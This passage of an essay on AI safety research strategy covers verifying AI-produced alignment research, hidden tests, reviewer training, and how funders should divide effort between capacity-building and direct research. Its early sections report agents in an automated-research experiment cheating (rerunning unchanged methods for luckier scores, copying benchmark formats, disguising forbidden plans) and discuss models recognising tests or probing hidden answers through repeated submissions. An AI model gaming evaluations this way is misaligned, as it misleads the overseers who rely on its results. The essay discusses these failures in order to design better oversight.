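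A developer then has to combine many results into one judgement about whether the next model is safe. That judgement can be badly wrong even if no single study contains a mistake, because the studies may share an assumption. Suppose ten studies look for a hidden goal, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models represent goals, and would all fail if it were wrong. If there is a 5 percent chance that it is wrong, the chance that all ten miss the goal is at least 1 in 20.

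Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one AI model share much more, including their training. They can also produce so many papers that nobody can trace how the papers depend on one another. Physicists correct their mistakes when later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because they may discover a mistake by releasing a dangerous model.

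In the August experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before each run and confirmed the cases of cheating afterwards, so the same blind spots could affect both the research and the checks on it. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In 26 of them, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery". In others, it had copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor probably caught most of the obvious cases, because Opus 4.8 often wrote its intentions down, but the count excludes any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise as cheating.

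### How far people can check the work

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the April experiment, had already answered part of this argument in January, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike admits that Anthropic has made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, but thinks researchers can make much of alignment measurable with automated audits, or by writing a scoring guide and improving it whenever an agent finds a loophole. The first goal is also modest, because researchers only need an AI system that they can trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research. They could still read its work, because alignment is their specialty.

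*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) addressed much the same worry a year before Bowkis and colleagues. Carlsmith separates research by how people can judge it. Some work aims to raise a number, while other work resembles ordinary science, where people can test an explanation by making predictions and running more experiments. Conceptual work, such as deciding whether an overall safety argument holds, has to be judged mostly by thinking and arguing, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

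This order is sensible, and the two Anthropic experiments support its first step. It does not fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, because somebody still has to decide what the experiments imply about a more capable model, which Carlsmith accepts is partly a conceptual question. Leike's reply also depends on people having time to read. The August agents wrote a short paper for every method they tried, and at an hour per paper, one person would need 40 working weeks to read all 1,601.

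As long as people still check the important results, they can correct a recurring error by changing the agents' instructions. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long people will keep doing so and whether the field will use that time to learn how to check harder work. UK AISI's warning seems to apply most to safety judgements and least to claims that a method raises a particular score.

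### What mathematics can check

Mathematics, which has unusually good ways of checking results, shows what happens when AI systems produce important ones faster than people can. In July 2026, a counterexample found with an AI model showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test at every point, another set of polynomials can reverse it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Anyone who knows some calculus can check it by calculating a determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Learning why such formulas exist takes much longer, so Tao's digestion is useful even though nobody doubted the result.

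In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with its size. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof in Lean. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Decades of work on 3-SAT probably helped the field absorb the result this quickly, because complexity theorists could recognise which parts of the argument were essential.

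Checking a result is separate from understanding it. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, provided that the formal statement means what people think it means. It doesn't show which idea made the proof work or where else people could use that idea. A mathematician can safely rely on the theorem while waiting for a better explanation.

Alignment researchers can seldom check a conclusion directly. Nobody has a formal statement of "this model will not deceive its users" that a computer could check, and a proof about a simplified model might not apply to the real one. The most direct test would be to give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do harm, which nobody should do. Researchers have to use substitute tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Their conclusions may also stop holding when a new model is trained differently. Without a direct check, understanding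 why a method works becomes part of the evidence that it will keep working.

Some alignment results, like mathematical proofs, are relatively easy to check. If a prompt is said to make a model misbehave, anyone with access to the model can try it. Lean can check a proof about a debate protocol, although people still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions describe real AI systems. Confirming that a model has a flaw is generally easier than confirming that it has none. Funders can therefore expect AI systems to be most useful at first for finding failures, and should be slower to accept assurances from AI systems that a model is safe.

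### Trainees overtaken by AI

Fast progress can also discourage the people needed to understand the new results. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6. These answers are only expectations, and many respondents may stay. But if a large share left, mathematics would have more new results and fewer people able to explain them.

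Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has made a related objection to training more alignment researchers. He argues that perhaps half of new entrants will always trail AI systems, because by the time they had spent a year learning to do something, an AI system would do it better. The August experiment gives this objection some support. Its human participants averaged 2.5 years of experience, far more than someone leaving a twelve-week fellowship, and their ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

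One answer is that a funder cannot tell in advance which half of a programme's graduates will fall behind. If that half contributes nothing, each useful graduate costs twice as much, which may still be a good price. This answer is weaker if nine tenths contribute nothing.

People can be useful without being better than AI systems, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors in a set of papers. A second copy with the same blind spots will catch almost none of the rest, but a person who catches only 30 percent of them would reduce the share that gets through from 20 to 14 percent. This works only if the person examines the papers independently, since someone who relies on the same AI system's summaries may miss the same errors.

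Following a solution is also often easier than finding one. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. However, they were experienced researchers, and it is unknown whether a recent graduate could do the same. They also expect future ideas to be harder to verify.

Kwa's objection is therefore strong against training people to tune methods on established benchmarks, where an agent costs a few dollars an hour, but weaker against training them to design tests, find mistakes and interpret results. A programme could measure what its graduates add by giving the same flawed papers to an AI system alone and to recent graduates working with that system. If the graduates add nothing, the programme should change what it teaches or admit fewer people.

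### Records that people and machines can search

Research groups should start keeping records that both people and AI systems can use. The August agents had to describe each method, its data and its training settings before they saw any results, and the system then locked the description. This stopped them from inventing a reason for a result afterwards. A second AI system rejected descriptions that did not match the code.

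A useful record would also include the model that did the research, the number of attempts it made and the assumptions the conclusion depends on. The number of attempts matters because the best of 150 noisy scores will usually be too high. Listing assumptions in a standard form would let a reviewer find all the safety evidence that would fail if one of them were wrong.

The record should include failures too. Human researchers rarely publish them, but automated researchers can log every failed attempt with almost no extra effort. Wen and colleagues hope that these logs will save others from repeating the same mistakes. They also found that agents used one another's findings best when they could browse all of them as local files. A keyword search returns only what someone already knows to look for, which often limits human researchers also.

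Even good records will be too long to read in full. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an AI system to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then scoring those studies by how well they help another AI system predict the original conclusions. That would help people keep up, but a study would score just as well for accurately passing on a wrong conclusion as a right one.

### Hidden tests

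Automated researchers need tests that they cannot see or influence. In the August experiment, the hidden data was stored under a separate user account that the agents could not access. The April experiment showed that hiding the answers is not enough if an agent can submit thousands of guesses, because each score reveals a little about the answers. An outside team should therefore run the final test only once, on a new kind of task.

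The final test should include a larger model, since the idea tried on Claude Sonnet 4 failed at that step. The outside team should also write down beforehand what result would count as failure. Otherwise it is easy to blame a disappointing score on a bad setup.

### Reviewers who have practised on flawed papers

Checking AI research is a skill that people can practise. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team tells an AI system to hide errors in a set of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. A funder could turn this into a regular course of 40 papers, half of them flawed, with feedback after each one. The organisers should include real mistakes from research logs as well as planted ones, because people who plant errors will tend to choose the kind that people make.

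The score has to count false alarms. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of the 20 flawed papers and wrongly flags 4 of the 20 sound ones. If only one in twenty AI papers has a serious flaw, then in a set of 1,000 the reviewer would flag 35 of the 50 flawed papers and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so about five out of six warnings would be mistaken. Groups will need a quick second check, such as rerunning the main experiment, before they spend a week on each warning.

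The reviewers should use AI systems from more than one developer, which may reduce shared errors, though these systems learn from much of the same text. For a small random sample of important results, people should repeat the analysis from the raw data without AI help. This is slow, but it helps estimate how much the usual process misses.

### What people must understand themselves

Nobody can study every method that automated researchers produce, and most aren't worth studying. If a method only has to raise a score, and the hidden test is good, people can use it without studying how it works, as engineers do with a reliable component. They should save their effort for cases where a mistake would be both hard to notice and harmful.

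People should study the tests first, because an error in a test affects every result that depends on it. They need to know what each benchmark measures, which kinds of bad behaviour it leaves out and how an agent could cheat on it. Next, they should study the assumptions that several pieces of safety evidence share. After that, they should study any method that a company is about to use on its most capable model, at least well enough to say when it would stop working.

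A prediction is a good test of whether someone has reached that point. One method from the April experiment worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse on code. Someone who understood the method could have predicted this before the test. Groups could ask for such a prediction whenever they adopt an AI-produced method and record how often the predictions are right. If they are no better than chance, the group is using the method without having absorbed it, and should limit its use to situations where a failure would be noticed quickly and do little harm.

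## Dividing effort between capacity-building and direct research

Checking AI-produced research, maintaining tools and mentoring newcomers all take time from people who could be doing direct research. For a funder, the right split between capacity-building and direct research depends mostly on how many years are left before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, and on how much capacity the field gains from direct research anyway.

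### Ord's argument about timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when different kinds of work are most valuable. Existential risks are those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and Ord's main example was AI.

One reason to delay direct research is that people understand distant problems poorly, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy. For example, nobody could have studied the safety of transformer language models in 2014, because transformers did not exist until 2017.

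Other considerations favour an early start only for course setting, self-improvement and growth. Course setting means working out what a field should be doing, and a field with the wrong priorities gains more the sooner it changes them. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in skill or organisation, such as by getting a degree, which is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. Growth means using effort now to get more money or people later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although growth slows once the people most likely to be interested have joined.

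Ord also considered serial depth, the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and hiring more builders at the last minute doesn't help much. Research that needs many sequential stages should start early, even if nearsightedness makes it less accurate. Ord was least sure of this point because the examples from business involved a couple of years at most.

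Ord concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leave most research on specific risks until later. Such research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect or gives a movement something concrete to talk about. In each case, the research is worth doing early because it also builds capacity.

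The tenfold figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on the date. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years.

### The same argument with less time

If instead only three years remain, growth loses most of its advantage. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year is 237 times as large after 30 years, but only 1.7 times as large after three. Training also loses value. If a six-month course makes a researcher 20 percent more productive, it adds almost six years' worth of work over a 30-year career. Over three years it adds six months' worth, which only makes up for the time spent on the course.

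With three years left, Ord's reasoning favours direct research, along with any capacity-building that produces results within months. Nearsightedness matters much less, because researchers can already study systems similar to the ones they are worried about. Serial depth becomes a reason to begin direct research immediately, since a project with four stages of nine months each would take the whole three years. Course setting is still worthwhile if it is quick. A month spent checking whether the field is working on the right problem uses less than 3 percent of the time.

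But nobody knows how many years are left. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than a single one. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. He defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was already doubling the rate of scientific progress.

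Ord put the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80 percent of its expected value, and it beats an immediate alternative if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable. If the chance is 1 in 2, it has to be more than twice as valuable. The results AI systems have achieved in research and mathematics since March are a good reason to use a higher figure than Ord's.

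Ord advises hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI, when people will be least prepared, while keeping some projects that need longer, such as founding a research field or training students. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect these slower projects. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they take timelines into account.

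He also revised part of the 2014 account, arguing that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This makes direct work more valuable now, which in some cases matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late. Slow projects should also not depend on details such as which companies lead today and what technology they use, because these may have changed if transformative AI arrives in 2035.

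### The case for recruiting and training now

Asya Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) from what is often called the multiplier argument. According to this argument, someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career, instead of spending that time on direct work themselves, nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution.

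Bergal notes that this depends on how good the direct work would have been and how easy such friends are to persuade. Her evidence that persuasion works comes largely from testimonials and the career surveys discussed earlier, which cannot show what people would have done otherwise.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the same argument to the training non-profit BlueDot Impact. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10 percent more likely to join the field, BlueDot's team of seven has added nearly 100 careers. The 10 percent is an assumption, but even at 1 percent the team would have added about ten careers, more than the seven its own members could have spent on direct work. This comparison favours fieldbuilding only if the recruits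 are as good at direct work as BlueDot's staff would have been, and if nobody equally good would have taken the recruits' jobs.

Bergal says short timelines weaken the argument for capacity-building less than one might expect, because people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. She makes an exception for work with much younger people. Her observation is encouraging, but it describes the people who succeeded quickly and doesn't give the average time for everyone who started.

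Bergal says she doesn't "have a rigorous method of comparing" capacity-building with direct work. When she joined Coefficient Giving in 2021 and divided her time between the two kinds of grant, she judged capacity-building several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. Opportunities in technical research have improved since then, but she still thinks many people research organisations are now hiring could do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he didn't know how many of them could do this, but he thought the MATS fellowship had been at least competitive with Redwood as a way of getting more safety research done.

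Bergal uses "capacity" to mean talented people working on catastrophic risks. She would like to see projects such as videos, student retreats and workshops for policymakers. These may well bring people in, but the multiplier argument supports building absorptive capacity only to the extent that recruits know something new or learn to use ideas from outside.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that people do too little capacity-building, but describes it as complementary to direct work. He wants people who do direct work to spend more of their time on capacity-building. That seems right especially for mentoring, since someone who stopped doing research three years ago may be teaching methods that no longer matter.

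### A worked budget

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A funder has 10 units of effort, gives x of them to capacity-building and spends the rest on direct research. The total value is

(10 − x) + B · (1 − exp(−0.1K)), with K = 2 + x + d · (10 − x)

Each unit of direct research produces one unit of value now. B is what future insights would be worth, on average, if the field could use all of them. K is the field's absorptive capacity, which starts at 2. The bracketed term after B is the share of those insights that the field can use. This share rises more and more slowly as K grows, reaching 39 percent when K is 5 and 63 percent when K is 10. The capacity by-product, d, is the capacity that one unit of direct research adds, relative to what one unit of dedicated capacity-building adds.

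With B = 40 and d = 0.3, the best x is about 7.6, so the funder should spend three quarters of the budget on capacity. If B is only 20, the best x is 0. It is also 0 if B stays at 40 but d is 0.6. The table shows how quickly the answer changes with d when B is 40.

| Capacity by-product (d) | Best x out of 10 | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 28.1 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 28.7 |
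| 0.5 | 0 | 30.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 32.0 |

The by-product has such a large effect because it reduces the value of capacity-building in two ways. When the funder moves a unit from direct research to capacity-building, K gains 1 but loses d, so the net gain is 0.7 if d is 0.3 and only 0.4 if d is 0.6. A high d also means that the field already has a lot of capacity before the funder pays for any, so adding more helps less. Starting from a budget with no capacity-building, moving a small amount of effort into it is worth 1.70 per unit when d is 0.3 and 0.72 when d is 0.6. Each unit moved also gives up 1 in direct research, so the move is worthwhile only when d is 0.3.

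The exact split matters less than the table suggests. When d is 0.3, any x from 5 to 10 gives a total within 1 percent of the best. A funder who thinks d is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6 should choose an x of about 3, which is reasonable in both cases.

Raising d may be worth more than finding the best x. At d = 0.3, the best x gives a total 2.4 higher than spending nothing on capacity. Raising d to 0.6 adds another 3.9. A funder could try to raise d by paying for a junior researcher on each project, or for the time to release code and write up failures. The formula doesn't include the cost of these measures, but they avoid some of the argument over how to divide the budget.

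B depends on timelines because it should include only insights that arrive in time to be used. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that they come too late, B falls from 40 to 32, and with d = 0.3 the best x falls from 7.6 to 4.4. If the chance is 1 in 2, B falls to 20 and the best x is 0. However, automated alignment researchers could produce many more insights in the time that remains, which would raise B again, so a short timeline is not always a reason to cut capacity-building.

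In the formula, a unit of capacity-building is equally useful whoever does it, so the formula leaves out Greenblatt's point. One way to include it is to add 0.05 · x · (10 − x) to K, which gives extra capacity when the funder supports both activities. With B = 40 and d = 0.6, the best x then rises from 0 to about 2.3. If the two activities are complements, putting everything into either one is usually a mistake.

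### Estimating the by-product

Nobody has measured how much absorptive capacity alignment researchers gain from direct research. To find out, a funder could recruit forty researchers willing to take six months away from their projects. Half, chosen at random, would continue their projects, and the other half would study a neighbouring field with its specialists. Before and after the six months, all forty would try to replicate an unfamiliar result in a fixed time, with a different result on each occasion. If the scores of those who continued their projects improve by 6 points and the scores of those who studied improve by 15, then d, the ratio of the two gains, is 6/15, or 0.4.

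Forty people would be too few to estimate d precisely. If individual improvements typically differ by about 10 points, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Narrowing that range to between 0.3 and 0.5 would take about 400 people, more than most funders could arrange.

Estimating d from records is cheaper. For each insight in an audit like the one described earlier, the auditor can trace where the people and tools that made it usable came from. Suppose direct research received 80% of spending and supplied half of those people and tools, while dedicated capacity-building received the other 20% and supplied the other half. Direct research then supplied a quarter as much per unit of spending, so d is 0.25. The auditor will have to make some arbitrary decisions, such as how to count a researcher who learned from both, but comparing the results of two auditors working separately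 would show how much those decisions affect the estimate.

A single d for the whole field would be misleading. If Leahy and Neary are right, d may be high for nearby ideas and close to zero for distant ones. A funder can leave nearby ideas largely to direct research and spend the capacity-building budget on distant ones.

The by-product also depends on who does the research. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students, but that an academic with little interest in mentoring will develop few people. When AI agents do most of the work, the people in charge may learn very little from it. So d for people should fall as research becomes more automated, unless groups deliberately study what the agents find. This expected fall strengthens the case for a separate capacity budget.

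### Earlier models

Several people have tried to calculate how to spread spending over time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder trying to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every area) goes well. The funder can save money, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over AI developers. In the model, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as research and influence accumulate.

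They concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3 percent of their capital each year, should spend between 5 and 35 percent. The highest rate was for a world in which AI arrives early and is hard to make safe. But the model had about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who chose the values, had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". When Cook varied nearly all of the inputs at random, the best fixed rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent.

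One input in that model comes closest to representing capacity built as a by-product of research: whether existing research makes further research easier. It might do so by attracting talent and dividing problems into parts that more people can work on. It might also make further research harder, because newcomers have more to learn and progress comes to depend on a few hard problems. Cook and Corlouer couldn't tell which effect was stronger, so they set the input to zero.

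Their second model is closer to a choice between capacity-building and direct research. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills and trust, and can use some of it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. They call this "crunching". If AI had an even chance of arriving by 2030, the funder should crunch 5 to 10 percent of the stock each year. For 2040 or 2050, it should crunch at most about 3 percent a year for the time being.

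In all the results in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, crunching peaked after the year in which AI was most likely to arrive. One commenter found this "super counterintuitive" and wondered whether it showed that the model was wrong. The late peak follows from the assumption that capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and never by less than about 20 percent. At those rates, waiting another year gives the funder so much more capacity that it is worth missing the most likely date. If growth levels off, as Ord expected in 2014, there is much less reason to wait. Crunching also adds nothing to the stock in this model (d is zero by assumption), which makes waiting look even better.

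*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model of spending over time. In it, donors make one decision per decade for two centuries and spend money only on safety research until general AI arrives. These simplifications made the calculation manageable, but a model with ten-year steps can't help someone choose between a twelve-week fellowship and a research grant.

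In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, instead compared individual programmes. It measured their benefits in years of research by a scientist of average ability on a moderately relevant topic, adjusted for talent, relevance and date. It estimated that each million dollars produced 4.7 of these years when spent on the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students, 140 on a student group at a leading university, 3,300 on a workshop at a machine learning conference, and 29,000 on a social event at the same conference. Paying a talented scientist to do a year of direct research produced 170 per million dollars.

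The estimate for the social event is more plausible than it looks. One year of that talented scientist's work counted as 84 units, so the $5,200 event had to produce the equivalent of only about two such years. Still, most of the inputs were quick guesses, and a range of more than 6,000 to 1 between programmes is reason to doubt the extremes. If even part of that range is real, choosing the right programme matters far more than choosing between capacity-building and direct research in general.

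The Center's estimates depended heavily on its assumption that research loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay. It chose this discount because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, one year of research now is worth as much as six years of research eight years later. If research instead becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, as Ord's point about nearsightedness would suggest, one year of research now is worth 0.23 of a year of research eight years later. The Atlas Fellowship's participants were so young that its score fell from 340 to 4.7 once the Center allowed for delay, changes in productivity over a career and people leaving the field.

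These units also measure research done rather than ideas absorbed, so a programme that taught people to make better use of other fields would get credit only if they then did more or better research of their own.

### How growing the field could do harm

In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd of MATS acknowledged three worries about rapid growth: there may be too few jobs for the people who finish training, some of them may end up making AI more capable, and an influx of naive or overly deferential newcomers may lower the quality of the field's thinking.

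Part of the reply to the concern about jobs is that alumni create them. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that around 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including the testing organisation Apollo Research. That would be about 45 founders, which is impressive but not enough to close the gap between the number of people finishing fellowships and the number of new posts.

Kidd later reported that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. The 2024 alumni survey had shown a much more favorable ratio of about 35 to 1, with 49 percent of respondents in alignment jobs and 1.4 percent in capabilities jobs. The classification is also uncertain. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who described their work as capabilities, but one of them was supporting safety start-ups at an incubator. Conversely, someone with a safety job at an AI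 company might be helping it release a better product.

At 8 to 1, the programme does harm overall only if one capabilities recruit does more damage than eight safety recruits do good. Kidd thinks a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every hundred people in capabilities work, though he also considers one for every ten reasonable. His reasoning is convincing for typical researchers but less so for the rare person who founds a major company, whose effect could exceed that of everyone else in the programme.

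Critics say this has already happened. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted, loosely speaking, from earlier efforts to get people interested in AI risk. If so, the field's recruitment may have done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this plausible but said that anyone who counts harms so broadly must count benefits the same way, including the existence of a community that had thought about the problem for years. Another reply was that AI now attracts so much money and interest that further recruitment can hardly speed it up.

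Nobody can settle the historical question, because it requires knowing how AI would have developed without those companies. The reply about the future is stronger. A funder can also apply Habryka's rough test of whether a programme sends people where they will have incentives to build more powerful AI, or where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. The test would count against some placements at AI companies, even in safety teams, but the funder would also have to consider the access to models that those jobs provide.

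Recruiters can also drive people away. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, since they have high standards and other good options. It thinks this happens rarely, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Since nobody knows how many people are put off, a funder should be wary of paying for a mediocre introduction to the field, even one that reaches very capable people.

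### When recruiting should stop

The multiplier argument, that recruiting a researcher produces more research than doing the work oneself, holds only up to a point because each recruit needs time to become useful. If recruiting were always better, every recruit should recruit too, and nobody would do any research.

Suppose a recruiter brings in g equally good people a year, and each needs L years of training. With T years left, each recruit will do T − L years of research. A year of recruiting therefore produces about g · (T − L) years of research, and it is worth doing only while that is more than the one year of research the recruiter could have done instead. If a recruiter brings in one person every two years and training takes a year, recruiting should stop when three years remain. If the recruiter brings in two people a year and training takes six months, it can continue until one year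 remains.

Some people have to do research even before that point, because recruits need mentors and a field without results will struggle to attract good people. Growth also slows as recruiters run out of interested people, so g should fall over time. A programme that plans around its early success rate will go on recruiting for too long.

### If most of the impact comes from elsewhere

Habryka has a more basic objection to the comparison: he thinks very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research. In his view, most of their impact comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and how the risks might be reduced, and some comes from building tools that help governments or companies coordinate. He considers most current alignment research useless, but says the same of most work in any field.

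This would affect how much a funder should spend on research more than how they should divide it. In the worked example, if direct research and future insights are both worth a tenth as much as the funder thought, the best x stays the same. It changes only if one of them loses a larger share of its value than the other. Habryka's view also suggests a third use for the money, explaining AI to people outside research. A funder who agrees should set money aside for that before dividing the rest.

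Thomas Kwa, who earlier expressed doubts about newcomers who trail AI systems, replied that being able to contribute to research still matters, because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with someone who can't. He accepted that his doubts apply much less to policy and communications. That fits another 80,000 Hours figure of only about 300 non-research fellows trained in 2026, far fewer than the research fellows.

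### New money and scarce people

More money may soon be available than the field can spend well. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, and many people expect large donations from Anthropic's staff and early investors. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that as money becomes plentiful, good people and projects become the limiting factor, so funders should start building capacity before the money arrives.

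The argument is sound, but the expected money may not come. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that people in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the field, had $32.3 billion to give. More than half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his company FTX collapsed the following month. Donations from Anthropic's shareholders also depend on the value of one company. A funder should therefore prefer capacity that would still be useful if donations were half as large as expected, such as experienced mentors, to a training programme that needs more and more grants to employ its graduates.

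When money is plentiful, a funder is mainly dividing its staff's time. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander objected that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Part of the answer was that the staff had no time to reassess organisations whose needs had recently grown.

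80,000 Hours gives a similar example from the policy institute IAPS. One round of its fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. In such cases, the 10 units in the worked example should represent hours of the scarcest people's time. A $2 million training grant that takes up half of a leading researcher's year may displace more direct research than a $5 million grant for computing.

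### Choosing a split

A funder can work through the choice in a few days, using ranges wherever there is no good evidence:

1. Decide which resource is scarcest, usually the time of senior researchers or of people who can assess grants, and measure both kinds of work in that.
2. List the capacity projects separately, with the date when each would first help someone use an idea. Reduce its value by the chance that transformative AI arrives before then.
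3. Remove the projects that only add more people with knowledge the field already has, unless there are jobs waiting for them.
4. For each direct project, estimate how much capacity it will leave behind and whether a small extra payment would increase that. Make those payments first.
5. Calculate the best split with low and high values of B and d, and choose one that does reasonably well in all four cases.
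6. Write down which result would change the split, and check it every six months.

Someone with no information about B or d might start by giving about a third of the scarce time to capacity-building, mostly for distant ideas that direct research will not prepare people for. This is a judgement whose main advantage is avoiding the worst outcomes in the worked example. A university department with many students should probably start lower because it trains people anyway, while a group that relies heavily on AI agents should start higher.

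### Signs that the split is wrong

The first signs of too much capacity-building are in what people do after training. If a growing share of graduates go on to run training programmes while research groups have stopped hiring, the field is recruiting for its own sake. Another sign is that mentors no longer have recent research of their own. A funder should also worry if nobody can name an outside idea that a programme's alumni have used within two years, or if only the developers of new tools use them.

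Too little capacity-building is harder to notice, because the number of published results can keep rising for some time. The clearest sign is that other groups take longer and longer to replicate important findings. Groups may also turn down good collaborators because nobody has time to supervise them, or the same few people may be reviewing every grant, mentoring every fellow and checking every major result. If a whole line of work stops when one of them leaves, the field had less capacity than readers would infer from its publications.

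Some popular statistics are weak evidence about either problem. A rise in fellowship applications shows that people want to join the field, but doesn't show that the field needs them. Unspent money may mean that there are too few good projects or too few people to assess them, and the funder needs to find out which before moving any of it.
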